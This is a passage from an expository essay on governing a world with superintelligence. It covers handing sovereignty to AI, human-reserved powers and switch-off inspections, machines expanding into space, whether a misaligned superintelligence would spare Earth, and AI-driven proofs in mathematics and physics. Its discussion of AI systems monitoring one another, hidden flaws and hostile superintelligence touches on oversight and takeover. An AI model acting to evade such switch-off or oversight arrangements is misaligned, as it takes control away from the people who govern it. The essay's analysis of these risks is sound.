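The plan also ends in a handover, around 2040, when people give AI the sovereignty layer that Alexander describes. The extra years would help people understand that choice, and a working international deal would make it easier to refuse, but neither would make it easier to reverse. Much of the advice on whether the systems were ready would come from AI, although under the plan, systems from different companies and countries would monitor one another.

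### Many AIs answering to many people

A second approach is to prevent any single AI or group of owners from gaining the final say. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, defends this broad approach in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He criticises what Alexander calls "plan C", in which the more careful companies build dangerous AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same as openly trying to dominate the world, since in both cases a small group races for power because it believes itself to be good. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause.

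Spreading AI widely protects people only if no system pulls far ahead of the rest. If AI can improve itself, a lead of a few months might become permanent, which is why *AI 2040* combines wide access with a ceiling on capability. The systems must also reliably serve their users, because a million assistants from one company, all with the same hidden flaw or the same company instructions, would amount to a single power.

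People who each have a loyal AI can still have unequal power if some have more compute. Suppose a tenant is in a dispute with her landlord, who can pay for a thousand times as much compute as she can. Her AI may advise her honestly, and she may still lose. Citizens would need a guaranteed share of compute, or courts that did not favor the side with more of it.

Alexander expects AIs with different values to settle their differences through "incomprehensible economic bargaining". People would see the resulting treaty or budget but couldn't judge whether their own AI had got them a good deal. They could still compare results, as clients do with lawyers, and switch to another AI if theirs kept doing badly. That works for a tenancy dispute, which people can repeat with a different adviser, but poorly for a one-off bargain over who controls an army.

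### Powers reserved for people

Governments could also keep certain decisions for people, however well machines might make them. Good candidates are rare decisions in which a week's delay does little harm, such as amending the constitution, appointing judges, or renewing an AI's authority to run an agency. A human veto on each shot in air defence would be far more dangerous, because the missile might land before the person decided. People could instead set the rules beforehand and judge the results afterwards.

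People would keep their reserved powers longer if control returned to them by default. Suppose the AI that runs the flood agency loses its authority after four years unless parliament votes to renew it. Parliament could then end the arrangement by doing nothing, rather than having to fight to dismiss a system that everyone relied on. But if nobody else could run the agency the next day, members would renew the mandate every time. To be able to refuse, parliament would need trained staff who regularly took over from the AI, and it would have to accept worse flood control while they practised.

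Whoever holds these powers may be dangerous too. *liberty by design up to speed version* warns that if a country automates its military and executive without strengthening its checks and balances, its leaders could gain so much power that people never regain their freedom. Sharing command of military drones among several institutions would guard against a would-be dictator only if each institution had advice from AI systems that the others did not control, and a reliable way to tell whether those systems were being honest.

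Rivals would also have to accept similar delays. A country that practises running things by hand, splits its military command and waits for parliament to vote will be slower than one that does none of this. If the gap is small, a rich country can tolerate it, as democracies already tolerate the slowness of elections and jury trials. If it is large, countries will probably need an international agreement to keep their reserved powers, much like the one in *AI 2040*, with inspectors checking that people in each country can still switch the machines off.

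## Humans on Earth and machines in space

Inspectors and engineers can oversee machines only if they can reach them. They can reach machines on Earth, but nearly all the energy and raw material in the Solar System is elsewhere, and machines can collect it far more easily than people can.

### Why space suits machines better than bodies

The Curiosity rover recorded about 1.8 millisieverts of radiation a day on its way to Mars in 2011 and 2012, and about 0.64 a day on the surface. At those rates, an astronaut who spent a year travelling there and back and 500 days on the ground would receive nearly 1,000 millisieverts, more than the 600 NASA allows over a career.

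Weightlessness is also hard on the body. Astronauts can lose 1% or more of the mineral in their hip bones each month, and many return with changes to their eyes. Gravity is 38% of Earth's on Mars and 17% on the Moon, and doctors don't know whether either is enough to keep an adult healthy or let a child develop normally. The longest anyone has lived in partial gravity is the three days that the last Apollo crew spent on the Moon.

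People also have to bring a livable environment with them. The International Space Station recovers 98% of its water but still needs deliveries of food. In 1991, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a complex of greenhouses in Arizona designed to recycle everything. Within 16 months, soil microbes had reduced the oxygen in the air from 21% to about 14%, and the managers had to pump in more.

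A machine needs only power, cooling and some shielding. Radiation damages chips too, but a spare can take over and reload its memory from a backup. The difference matters most on long journeys. At its present speed, the Voyager 1 probe would take about 75,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. A ship at a tenth of the speed of light would take more than 40 years, and a human crew would need food, air and a way to get along throughout. A machine mind could stay switched off until it arrived. Once a suitable computer was running at the destination, more minds could follow as data sent by laser.

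Machines could also multiply in space. *Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes how a spacecraft could use asteroid material to build copies of itself, including 3D-printed circuits for a neural network. Engineers have not yet built such a machine. If they did, and every probe made one copy a year, one probe would become a trillion in 40 years.

In *The End of Astronauts* (2022), the astrophysicists Martin Rees and Donald Goldsmith argue that robots can explore the Moon and Mars more cheaply and safely than people. They expect the gap to widen because robots, unlike human bodies, keep improving. They would leave human spaceflight to private adventurers who accept the risk.

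Astronauts have covered ground much faster than rovers. The last Apollo crew drove about 36 kilometres across the Moon in three days, while the Mars rover Opportunity took nine years to go as far. Opportunity was slow partly because its drivers were on Earth and had to plan each move in advance. A rover with a superintelligence on board could plan its own moves without waiting for instructions.

### The case for human settlers

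People might still want to live in space even if they are not needed there as explorers. The usual argument, which SpaceX's founder Elon Musk has made for years, is that a self-sufficient city on Mars would survive a disaster on Earth. Such a city would be a reasonable precaution against an asteroid or a pandemic, but it would offer little protection against a hostile superintelligence, which could travel to Mars more easily than people could.

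Another argument is that settlers in space could found new societies without anyone having to give up land. A religious community that keeps losing its children to the entertainment of a nearby society might do better if it were millions of kilometres away.

Superintelligence would also make settlement much easier. In the 1970s, the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed large habitats that would spin to imitate gravity. At a distance r from the centre, a habitat turning at ω radians per second produces an acceleration of

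a = ω²r

A wheel with a radius of 224 metres, turning twice a minute, would give its residents the same weight as on Earth. A few tonnes of rock over each square metre would stop most of the radiation. Robots could build the whole habitat from asteroids before anyone moved in. The limits of the human body therefore make settlement within the Solar System expensive but probably don't rule it out. Settlers would gain more space but not much independence, because they would rely on machines for their air.

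Sending humans to other stars is harder to justify. At a tenth of the speed of light, each kilogram has 4.5 × 10^14 joules of kinetic energy. A 1,000-tonne ship, which is modest for a crew that must live aboard for decades, would have about three quarters as much energy as humanity now uses in a year, not counting the fuel to slow down. A one-kilogram probe would have a millionth as much.

### How much energy lies beyond Earth

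From the Sun, Earth is a small disc. The fraction of sunlight that falls on it is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere as large as Earth's orbit:

πR² / 4πd² = (R/2d)²

Earth's radius, R, is 6,371 kilometres and its distance from the Sun, d, is 149.6 million kilometres, so this fraction is about 4.5 × 10^-10, or one part in 2.2 billion.

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and nearly 9,000 times as much reaches Earth as sunlight. If energy use grew by 18% a year, the rate at which the economy grows in Korinek and Suh's simulations of full automation, it would match all the sunlight falling on Earth in about 55 years and the Sun's entire output in about 185. Supplying that energy from reactors on the ground would overheat the planet long before then, so an economy growing at this rate would have to move most of its industry into space.

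Suppose people kept all of Earth's sunlight and machines used 1% of the Sun's output. People would have less than one part in 20 million of the energy in use, but each of 8 billion people would have about 22 million watts, compared with about 2,500 today. People would be extremely disempowered relative to machines without being short of anything.

A country or company could do the same to its rivals. *How to Make the Future Better* warns that whoever first collects the Solar System's unclaimed resources could turn a temporary technical lead into permanent superiority without fighting. Guests on Forethought's podcast episode *Space, AI, and US Launch Dominance (with Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson)* (2026) discuss why SpaceX's Starship rocket could give the United States about 99% of the world's launch capacity, and whether the country might use that lead to lock others out. A reader of *3 Stages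 of Competition for the Long Term Future* replies that the race would start on Earth, because anyone who can build self-copying factories in space can also build them there. If so, the contest might be over before the first solar collector orbits the Sun.

### Governing colonies light years away

The nearest star to the Sun is 4.2 light years away, so someone on Earth who sent a question there would wait about eight and a half years for an answer. In that time, a machine there that thought a thousand times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 8,500 years to reconsider its views.

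Over larger distances, even punishing a crime becomes impractical. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that if someone conquered a galaxy, its neighbours might not hear of it for millions of years, and would then have little reason to spend resources on a response. The essay develops a proposal, mentioned in passing in AI 2040's plan for space, to put a superintelligent guard on every probe that leaves the Solar System. The guard would stay strong enough to overpower anyone in the new colony, and would let further probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. It would stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others, creating suffering on a vast scale, or running any experiment that might destroy the universe, if physics allows that. Otherwise, the colonists could govern themselves.

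A bad set of rules could then last forever. If all the guards were identical, one flaw would put every colony at risk. Varying the designs would reduce that risk but make it more likely that at least one design had a flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme unless engineers could guarantee that the guards would enforce only the agreed rules. Voters on Earth could send amendments, but a distant colony might receive them thousands or millions of years later, so people's influence over most of space would come from what they decided before the first launch.

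### Would machines leave Earth to people?

The hopeful argument is that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by sparing Earth, because it could still take all of the Sun's light except the one part in 2.2 billion that reaches Earth.

Eliezer Yudkowsky answered this in a 2024 essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Earth receives a tiny fraction of the Sun's light. He observed that the same fraction of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's fortune would be about $77, and that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He also argued that sparing Earth would require a deliberate choice, because a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would leave Earth in the dark unless the machines kept a gap open as the planet moved along its orbit. The collectors would give off waste heat as infrared, but plants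 cannot grow on infrared.

Let v be the value a machine places on people living on Earth, as a fraction of the value of everything it could do with the Sun's whole output. If every unit of energy is equally useful to it, it spares Earth's sunlight when

v > 4.5 × 10^-10

A machine with even a slight concern for people would pass this test. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has made a similar argument, and training on human writing might well give a machine such a concern. Yudkowsky assumes that the machine can always use more energy and that v is zero, in which case it would give up no energy for people.

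A machine that cared slightly about humanity might also care about the wrong thing. It might be satisfied with keeping a thousand people in an enclosure or storing brain scans, either of which would take fewer resources than preserving a planet. Billionaires similarly give money to causes that interest them. Jeff Bezos, for example, paid to raise Apollo rocket engines from the floor of the Atlantic, which did not help anyone who needed $77.

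The sunlight figure also understates how much the machines would give up in the early years by leaving Earth alone. Their first factories would be on Earth, along with the mines, power stations and cooling water those factories used, so the machines would expand more slowly just when speed mattered most to them. They would also have to make sure people did not build a rival superintelligence.

*Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* suggests selfish reasons for a superintelligent machine to spare people. A machine that expected to meet other civilisations might not want to be known for killing its makers. It might also put off wiping out humanity because it could not reverse the extinction. These reasons depend on what the machine believes about aliens, which nobody can predict.

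None of these arguments is conclusive, because they all depend on what a superintelligent machine would value, and no such machine exists to examine. Sparing Earth would require the machines to give up little, which helps humans if alignment has partly succeeded but not if it has failed completely. If the machines are obedient, their human owners would decide whether to spare Earth, and laws could constrain those owners.

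### What space law settles

All the major space powers have joined the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Article II forbids any country to appropriate the Moon, a planet or any other part of outer space by claiming sovereignty, by using or occupying it, or by any other means. Article VI makes each country responsible for what its companies do in space and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them.

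Under the Outer Space Treaty, no government can lawfully annex Mars, and a government must answer for any AI-run probe a company launches. That government is presumably also responsible for any copies the probe builds, although the treaty's drafters did not have self-copying machines in mind. It would have little ability to supervise copies around another star.

The Outer Space Treaty is unclear on whether a company may keep what it mines. A 2015 American law allows this, and Luxembourg passed a similar law in 2017. The treaty also doesn't limit how much sunlight anyone can collect, so a firm might collect much of the Sun's output without claiming a planet. Any country can withdraw from the treaty with a year's notice.

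Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) contrasts the older legal principle that space is "the province of all mankind" with decades of American deregulation, which it credits for SpaceX's dominance. Dinner's *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Trump proclaimed an American right to develop and settle the Solar System under US law. The Outer Space Treaty lets a country apply its laws to its own spacecraft and crews, but applying them to the ground under a settlement would be hard to reconcile with Article II, which bars national appropriation of outer space.

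Later that month, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites into orbit. Szondy (2026), in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, calls this the first US authorisation of its kind and puts the satellites' size at 70 to 75 metres. They would run on nearly constant sunlight and shed heat through radiators, according to Gough (2026), in *The ESO is Deeply Concerned About Space Data Centers*. The permit sets deployment deadlines, but CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* notes that it is still uncertain whether the plan is technically feasible.

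The million satellites would capture a tiny fraction of the Sun's output. Even if each were a 75-metre square of solar panel, together they would catch less than 0.005% as much sunlight as Earth does. They would ease the competition for land and energy that could push human wages below subsistence. But they would also change the night sky for everyone, an objection Gough reports from the European Southern Observatory, and a regulator in one country made the decision. This is consistent with Article VI, which requires governments to supervise their own companies and gives nobody else a vote.

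### Reserves, ownership and shares

*Sanctuary for Humans* proposes setting aside Earth or the whole Solar System for people forever. Its main reason is that people who fear being replaced cannot think clearly about what the rest of the universe should be for, and a guaranteed home would let them consider the question calmly. With perhaps a septillion (10^24) star systems in reach, reserving one would sacrifice almost nothing.

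Whether to reserve only Earth or the whole Solar System for people matters more than the essay suggests. Reserving the Solar System would give people two billion times as much sunlight as reserving Earth alone. But nobody can reach beyond the Solar System in the first decades of expansion, so reserving it would be hardest on machines and their owners in that period, when they had the least to spare.

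A reserve also needs someone to defend its boundary. In 1868, the United States promised the Black Hills to the Sioux by treaty. An army expedition found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. A century later, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux more than $100 million in compensation, but they have refused it because they want the hills. People on a reserved Earth would have even less power to resist than the Sioux did, though machines might also have less reason to come back for Earth's material when there is so much elsewhere.

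Alternatively, people could own the resources of space and have machines develop them. Owning nearby resources would resemble any other investment, since solar collectors could beam power to Earth and factories could ship goods back. But someone on Earth could never spend the income of a galaxy two million light years away, and would own little more than the right to say what should happen there. *On Owning Galaxies* ridicules the idea that shares in OpenAI will soon be exchangeable for moons and galaxies, arguing that property rights are unlikely to survive superintelligence at all.

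AI 2040's space governance plan would give everyone a claim to part of space. The AI Futures Project left the plan out of the scenario's main text because, according to Astral Codex Ten, the team feared that auctions of galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg estimated that probes travelling at 99% of the speed of light could reach about 4 billion galaxies, so an equal division would give each living person about half a galaxy.

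The claims in the plan are tradable, so rich people could buy up other people's galaxies. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* objects that this would make permanent the wealth differences of the decade when AGI arrived. More energy can keep a mind running for longer, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live roughly a thousand times as long as someone with one. The plan's designers considered a waiting period before anyone could sell, and releasing 10% of resources immediately, 10% after a century and 10% after a millennium. The essay proposes banning sales, as most countries ban the sale of organs. It also proposes allocating only the first 1,000 light years now and leaving each further shell to a later civic process. One reader pointed out that people might copy themselves to claim more in later rounds, and the author suggested counting all of someone's copies as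 one person.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that many people would sell, arguing that there may not be enough money on Earth to buy more than a small minority of the claims. The commenter also worries about leaving large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists. Another replies that mutual tolerance has worked better than religious war, and that no colony is likely to keep one dogma for thousands of years. That prediction may be too hopeful, since believers could ask their AI to keep them and their children faithful.

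Banning the sale of claims to space would keep people from losing them the way many Russians lost their privatisation vouchers. But every scheme for dividing up space needs an enforcer that can outlast all present governments. That would again require the guards on the probes, with the risk that their rules are badly written.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* lists delaying decisions about space among the ways to keep options open. Waiting would sacrifice little, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach very slowly. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the reachable universe shrinks by about one part in five billion a year, so a thousand years of discussion would lose about one part in five million. Getting everyone to wait would be hard, since whoever launched first could claim the most.

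### Would a safe, rich Earth be a loss?

If machines take over space and leave people a safe and wealthy Earth, life there might be very good. People usually mistreat other species because they are useful, like farmed chickens, or because protecting them is expensive. A mature superintelligence would have no use for people and could look after them with few of its resources. If it decided to keep them, it would have little reason to treat them badly. It could cure diseases, prevent wars and still leave people hard things to do for themselves. It would deny them only more energy and matter, because those are scarce even for a superintelligence.

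How much this limit matters depends on what people want. 22 million watts is plenty for someone who hopes for a long life among friends, but the limit would be much more serious for someone who hopes to live for a billion years or to grow into a mind as capable as the machines'.

The loss from keeping humans on Earth is greatest if we count people who might otherwise have existed. Earth could support perhaps tens of billions of people at a time, while billions of galaxies could support vastly more. If a larger number of good lives makes the world better, confining humanity to one planet would waste nearly all of that potential value, unless the machines' own lives were worth as much. Another view is that only people who will actually exist can be harmed, so confinement would not wrong those who are never born.

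If the machines later wanted Earth's orbit for something else, people would also have no leverage, because others would already own the resources that might have given them some. Accepting the arrangement is therefore partly a bet that the machines' values will stay the same for millions of years. Asking for more would be much easier at the beginning, while the machines still depend on human factories and power stations.

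## Discovery and achievement after machines surpass people

People who stayed on Earth could still study the rest of the universe, which takes far less energy than settling it. Only about one person in a thousand does research for a living, but many more take pride in what humanity has discovered. People would still have that knowledge after superintelligence. If a machine found a cure for Alzheimer's disease, patients would recover as well as if a professor had found it. But the professor would need another reason to do research, a problem mathematicians have had to think about since the summer of 2026.

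How much people lose depends on which parts of research machines take over. Researchers choose a question, find an answer, check it, understand it and decide how to use it. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, the mathematician Tao (2026) divides problem-solving in much the same way. He notes that mathematicians long used solved problems to measure progress toward their other goals, because anyone who solved a hard problem usually learned something worth teaching. AI can now supply a solution without anyone learning something in the process.

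### Finding and checking answers

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread out. The number of primes up to x is roughly

Li(x) = ∫ dt / ln t, taken from 2 to x.

If the hypothesis is true, this estimate is off by less than (√x · ln x) / (8π) for every x above about 3,000. For example, there are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The estimate is off by about 38,000, and the limit is about 1.1 million.

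In August 2026, Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis and failed, though it improved a related result, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude, written in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof by the next day, according to Yates's *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Other mathematicians ran it through several checking programs and made sure that the code stated the hypothesis correctly and did not exploit a flaw in the software.

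AI produced two other major proofs that autumn. In October, OpenAI released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another million-dollar problem. A committee of outside experts accepted the proof in November, but said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) that it relied on human work OpenAI had not properly credited. In early November, the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run by its AI research system. The theorem means that for yes-or-no questions on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot find the answer using exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

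AI has become about as good as human experts at the calculations of theoretical physics. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bengaluru, and a colleague collected 50 unpublished problems that would each take a leading expert about a day. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra appeared to solve nearly 90% of them. When the researchers showed it the human solutions to the rest, it argued that the humans had made the mistakes, and it was right, which brought its final score to 49 out of 50. Each correct answer cost less than $3.

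Checking is harder in physics, because a theory can be consistent and still be wrong about the world. Directly observing the quantum effects of gravity would take an accelerator about a million billion times as powerful as the largest one ever built, according to *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (2026). A superintelligence might therefore produce a theory of quantum gravity that neither it nor anyone else could test.

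### Choosing what to ask

Sous (2026) argues in *Is Physics Dead?* that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculations matter. In 1983, Robert Laughlin wanted to explain a strange behaviour of electrons in a magnetic field, but no computer could do the direct calculation. He guessed the form of the answer from its symmetries, and won a Nobel Prize for it.

AI still seems weaker at choosing the next step in research than at calculation. Sous wrote in September 2026 that even the best models often struggle to identify the next meaningful step in a research project, although they know the mechanics. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, expects AI to take most of the creative steps on its own by the summer of 2027, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网).

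Lehalle (2026), in *When Proofs Are Abundant, What Is a Paper For?*, calls it an illusion that a machine could come up with important problems by itself, because it would need to know about things nobody has yet expressed in its formal language. That may be true of a program that only manipulates formulas, but a superintelligence could read, run experiments and talk to people. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, predicts that AI will propose new conjectures and insightful definitions within a few years, according to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). People would still decide which answers they care about, although a machine might be better at predicting which ones.

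### Understanding an answer and using it

A few days after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge claimed a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted this was a joke and put the real length at about 60,000.

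Understanding improved quickly after that, mostly with the help of AI. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists what people did in the first ten days. Alpöge's colleagues and Claude cut the proof to about 300,000 lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at Waterloo, published a 265-page explanation that three AI systems had written under his direction. About ninety people and their coding agents examined a rival 940-page proof, written without AI, and found 293 false statements in it. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof was easier to understand. Scott Aaronson, one of the conjecture's two namesakes, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through and understood it.

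People still mostly decide what to do with discoveries, and they are falling behind. 虎嗅网 reports that physicists posted about 30% more papers on high-energy theory from January to October 2026 than in the same months of 2025, while growth in the previous 20 years had never exceeded 8% a year. Aaronson compares the supply of papers to an endless buffet with more excellent food than anyone can digest. New theories also have to wait for observations and experiments. People still run most of these, but that advantage is temporary if robots can run laboratories.

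### What researchers say about it

Yates compares the news of the Riemann proof to waking up and finding that a mountain outside the bedroom window has disappeared. Чанг (2026) reports in *Определена отрасль знаний, где ИИ бессилен* that the astrophysicist Janna Levin is trying to finish her current project before an AI does, and says little about it in case someone types the idea into a chatbot. A doctoral student writing anonymously in Proofs and Prompts' *Who will become the new mathematicians of Math 2.0?* (2026) is "heartbroken" about leaving academia, and is leaving because the profession is turning into something the student never signed up for, not because AI does better mathematics.

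Others are optimistic. *Letter to young mathematicians* (Slijepcevic, 2026) argues that a new way of creating value is replacing an old one, and that this is a major opportunity. *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) urges mathematicians to stop competing to own theorems and to earn recognition through judgement, teaching and deep understanding instead. Michael Brenner, a Harvard professor, told Chang that he wished he were a graduate student now. Several of these optimists have ties to companies that may benefit. Slijepcevic runs one, Etingof consults for Anthropic, and Brenner leads AI research for science at Google. This doesn't make them wrong, but their careers are safer than those of the students they are encouraging.

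Students have the most to lose because they learn by doing routine calculations. The physicist Andreas Karch says that students who work through enough mechanical problems eventually grasp the concepts behind them, and he can't see how they could skip that step. Some students now earn $80 to $100 an hour writing problems to train AI, which Karch considers good extra money but not a career. Raju has stopped taking doctoral students until he has a better idea of what they would face, according to 虎嗅网.

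Physicists also disagree about whether they would give up human physics for a theory of quantum gravity. Schwartz told Kagan-Kans he would, joking that it meant selling his soul to the devil. Juan Maldacena does not mind who creates the knowledge as long as people can understand it. Daniel Harlow of MIT would refuse. He says he probably wouldn't look at the result, and would find a bar where he could play the piano.

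People disagree about what research is for. Someone who mainly wants to know the answer will welcome a machine that finds it. Boston Review describes mathematics as one of the few remaining kinds of unalienated labour, meaning work that people do freely and recognise as their own. Someone who values mathematics for that reason gains nothing from a faster way to prove theorems.

### What happened to chess and Go

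Machines have played chess better than people since 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but the game has become much more popular. The website Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022 and 200 million in 2025, though many of those accounts are dormant. Audiences will watch weak players too. In June 2020, a Chess.com tournament for internet personalities, most of them beginners, was briefly the most-watched stream on Twitch. Matches between the strongest chess programs attract far fewer viewers.

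Go players had a harder time. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players ever, lost four of five games to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. He retired in 2019, aged 36, saying that even if he became the best player in the world, there was an entity that could not be defeated. He had grown up thinking of Go as an art in which two players looked for the best move together, and a machine was now better at finding that move.

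The Go professionals who kept playing improved. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. It used an AI program to estimate how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning compared with the program's own choice. The quality of play had changed little for decades, then rose after AlphaGo. Players also tried more moves that nobody had played before in the same position.

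Some of this was memorisation. In *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Choi, Kang and colleagues found the largest gains in the first 30 moves, where players can most easily copy openings learned from a machine. But in *After AI beat them, professional go players got better and more creative* (2023), the writer Henrik Karlsson reports an estimate that about 60% of the improvement came from moves that differed from the AI's. He adds that the records of AlphaGo's games had not been enough, and that play improved only about a year and a half after Lee's defeat, once players had open-source programs that showed their evaluation of each position. Mathematicians may likewise learn little from 17 million lines of code until they have tools for finding out why each part is there.

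### Why contests survive and shared projects may not

Volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of old video games from the finished programs. This work suits AI well because a computer can check whether the rebuilt program matches the original. On 15 October 2026, the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing, saying that AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media. People who only wanted the source code can now get more of it sooner, but the volunteers have lost a project that needed them.

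A chess player tries to beat another person, and the existence of stronger machines doesn't change who won. The volunteers were trying to produce something that didn't yet exist. If an AI finishes it in 2026 and they would have finished in 2030, their remaining work adds nothing to the result. Chess players can also start a new game, but a theorem can be proved for the first time only once.

Speedrunning, in which people try to complete video games as fast as possible, includes both kinds of activity. Some runners race by hand. Others use software to build an ideal run one button press at a time, which is closer to a shared search for the fastest route. Zhou describes a friend who had never run *Pokémon Blue* but set a world record of the second kind for it after a couple of days of prompting Claude. Nobody could set a record in the live races that way, because the rules require a person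 at the controls.

Mathematicians could turn part of their subject into contests, as school olympiads already do. They would need to exclude machines, which is practical in an exam hall but not during three years of work at home. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, and a co-author of a declaration on AI in mathematics says that some authors hide them. A researcher who proves a theorem unaided may therefore struggle to convince anyone that no AI helped. Contests would also keep only part of what mathematicians value, because olympiad winners show their skill on problems whose answers the examiners already know.

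Some shared projects will last because people enjoy the work itself, just as people still knit jumpers they could buy for less. They are more likely to last if each person's part is satisfying by itself. Tedious work that people put up with for the result is less likely to last, and research involves a lot of it.

### Is understanding an achievement?

Understanding a machine's discovery can be an achievement because it is difficult, people can fail at it and nobody can do it for them. A student who masters Einstein's theory of gravity has accomplished something, even though Einstein published it in 1915. The demanding test Tao suggests is whether someone can give a clear, expert-level talk on the result. By his standard, a proof that no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

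Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems the residue of mathematics and human understanding its product. If so, machines have taken over the less important part. That is some comfort to people who already have a job and time to read. But universities and governments have paid mathematicians partly for new results, and it is unclear how many they would pay to understand existing ones. Explaining results to others may not remain a human job either, since AI wrote much of the early guidance to the Riemann proof. Understanding would then be valuable to the person who has it, as fitness is, but others would have little reason to pay for it.

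AI may also make understanding harder to acquire. Tao points out that human authors who struggle with a step usually reveal it in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. A polished machine-written proof can make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao learned a great deal by struggling through the papers of the mathematician Jean Bourgain.

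Some explanations might be too long for anyone to follow. At ten seconds a line, reading the original Riemann proof would take almost 24 years of full-time work, while the shortened version would take about five months. The first version's length was therefore a poor guide to how hard the theorem is to explain. But mathematicians can't always expect to shorten a long proof this much. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement, whether it is provable. If every provable statement n symbols long had a proof of at most f(n) symbols, for some f that a computer can calculate, a program could decide this by trying every proof up to that length. So however fast f grows, some short theorems have only proofs longer than f(n). Nobody knows how many of the theorems people care about have only very long proofs.

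Groups can understand more than individuals. The proof that classifies all finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages by about a hundred authors, and different specialists vouch for different parts. If even a large group couldn't follow a machine's work, people would have to trust the machine. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that proof is special because anyone with enough skill can in principle check it without trusting anyone else, and that relying on the machine gives this up. Schwartz expects physicists to reach the point where they can no longer follow the machine's work by about the summer of 2028.

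People would probably accept practical discoveries that no one could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, because they could see patients' fevers fall. But people might have no safe way to test a machine's plan for altering the climate before carrying it out. They would then have to trust the machine to judge the risks as well as to make the discovery.

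A theory of quantum gravity that nobody could understand or test would be worth very little to people, because they mainly want such a theory in order to understand it. They could still study simpler versions, as readers of popular physics books do now. Most people who enjoy mathematics or physics have never done frontier research, and more is already known in these fields than anyone could learn in a lifetime. Professional researchers, who trained for years to make discoveries, would also be learning what is already known.

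## Whether people would be content without these roles

Although few people ever expected to make a scientific discovery, most have expected someone to need their work. If machines did that work too, and people lived comfortably on dividends or state payments, they might enjoy the freedom or be miserable. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what people would live for. The evidence comes from people who lost their jobs, retired, won lotteries or received a basic income.

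### What people would do all day

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would rise between four and eight times within a century. This would solve the "economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, but he feared a general "nervous breakdown" because evolution had fitted people for that struggle. As evidence, he wrote that most rich people without duties or ties had failed disastrously at living well, and that many well-off wives were unhappy because wealth had taken away their old tasks and they could find nothing more amusing to do.

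Keynes proposed dividing the remaining work into three-hour shifts, which he thought would satisfy most people's need to do something. British income per head has since risen four- or fivefold, within the range he predicted, but the average worker still works about twice the fifteen hours a week he proposed. His fear that people would struggle with so much leisure therefore remains largely untested. Superintelligence would also undermine his remedy, which assumed that some work would still need doing, because a three-hour shift at a task that a machine could finish in a second would be more like a hobby.

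The philosopher Bernard Suits thought something like hobbies would be enough. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts a rule against it because without the rule there would be no golf. In Suits's utopia, machines supply every good and every scientific question has been answered, so any activity that takes effort becomes a game. People can still build houses as a sport, and someone who loves research has to refuse to look up the answer.

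Suits was not entirely sure that people could bear a life of games. Near the end of the book, he imagines them deciding that such a life is not worth living and persuading themselves that the world really needs their hand-built houses.

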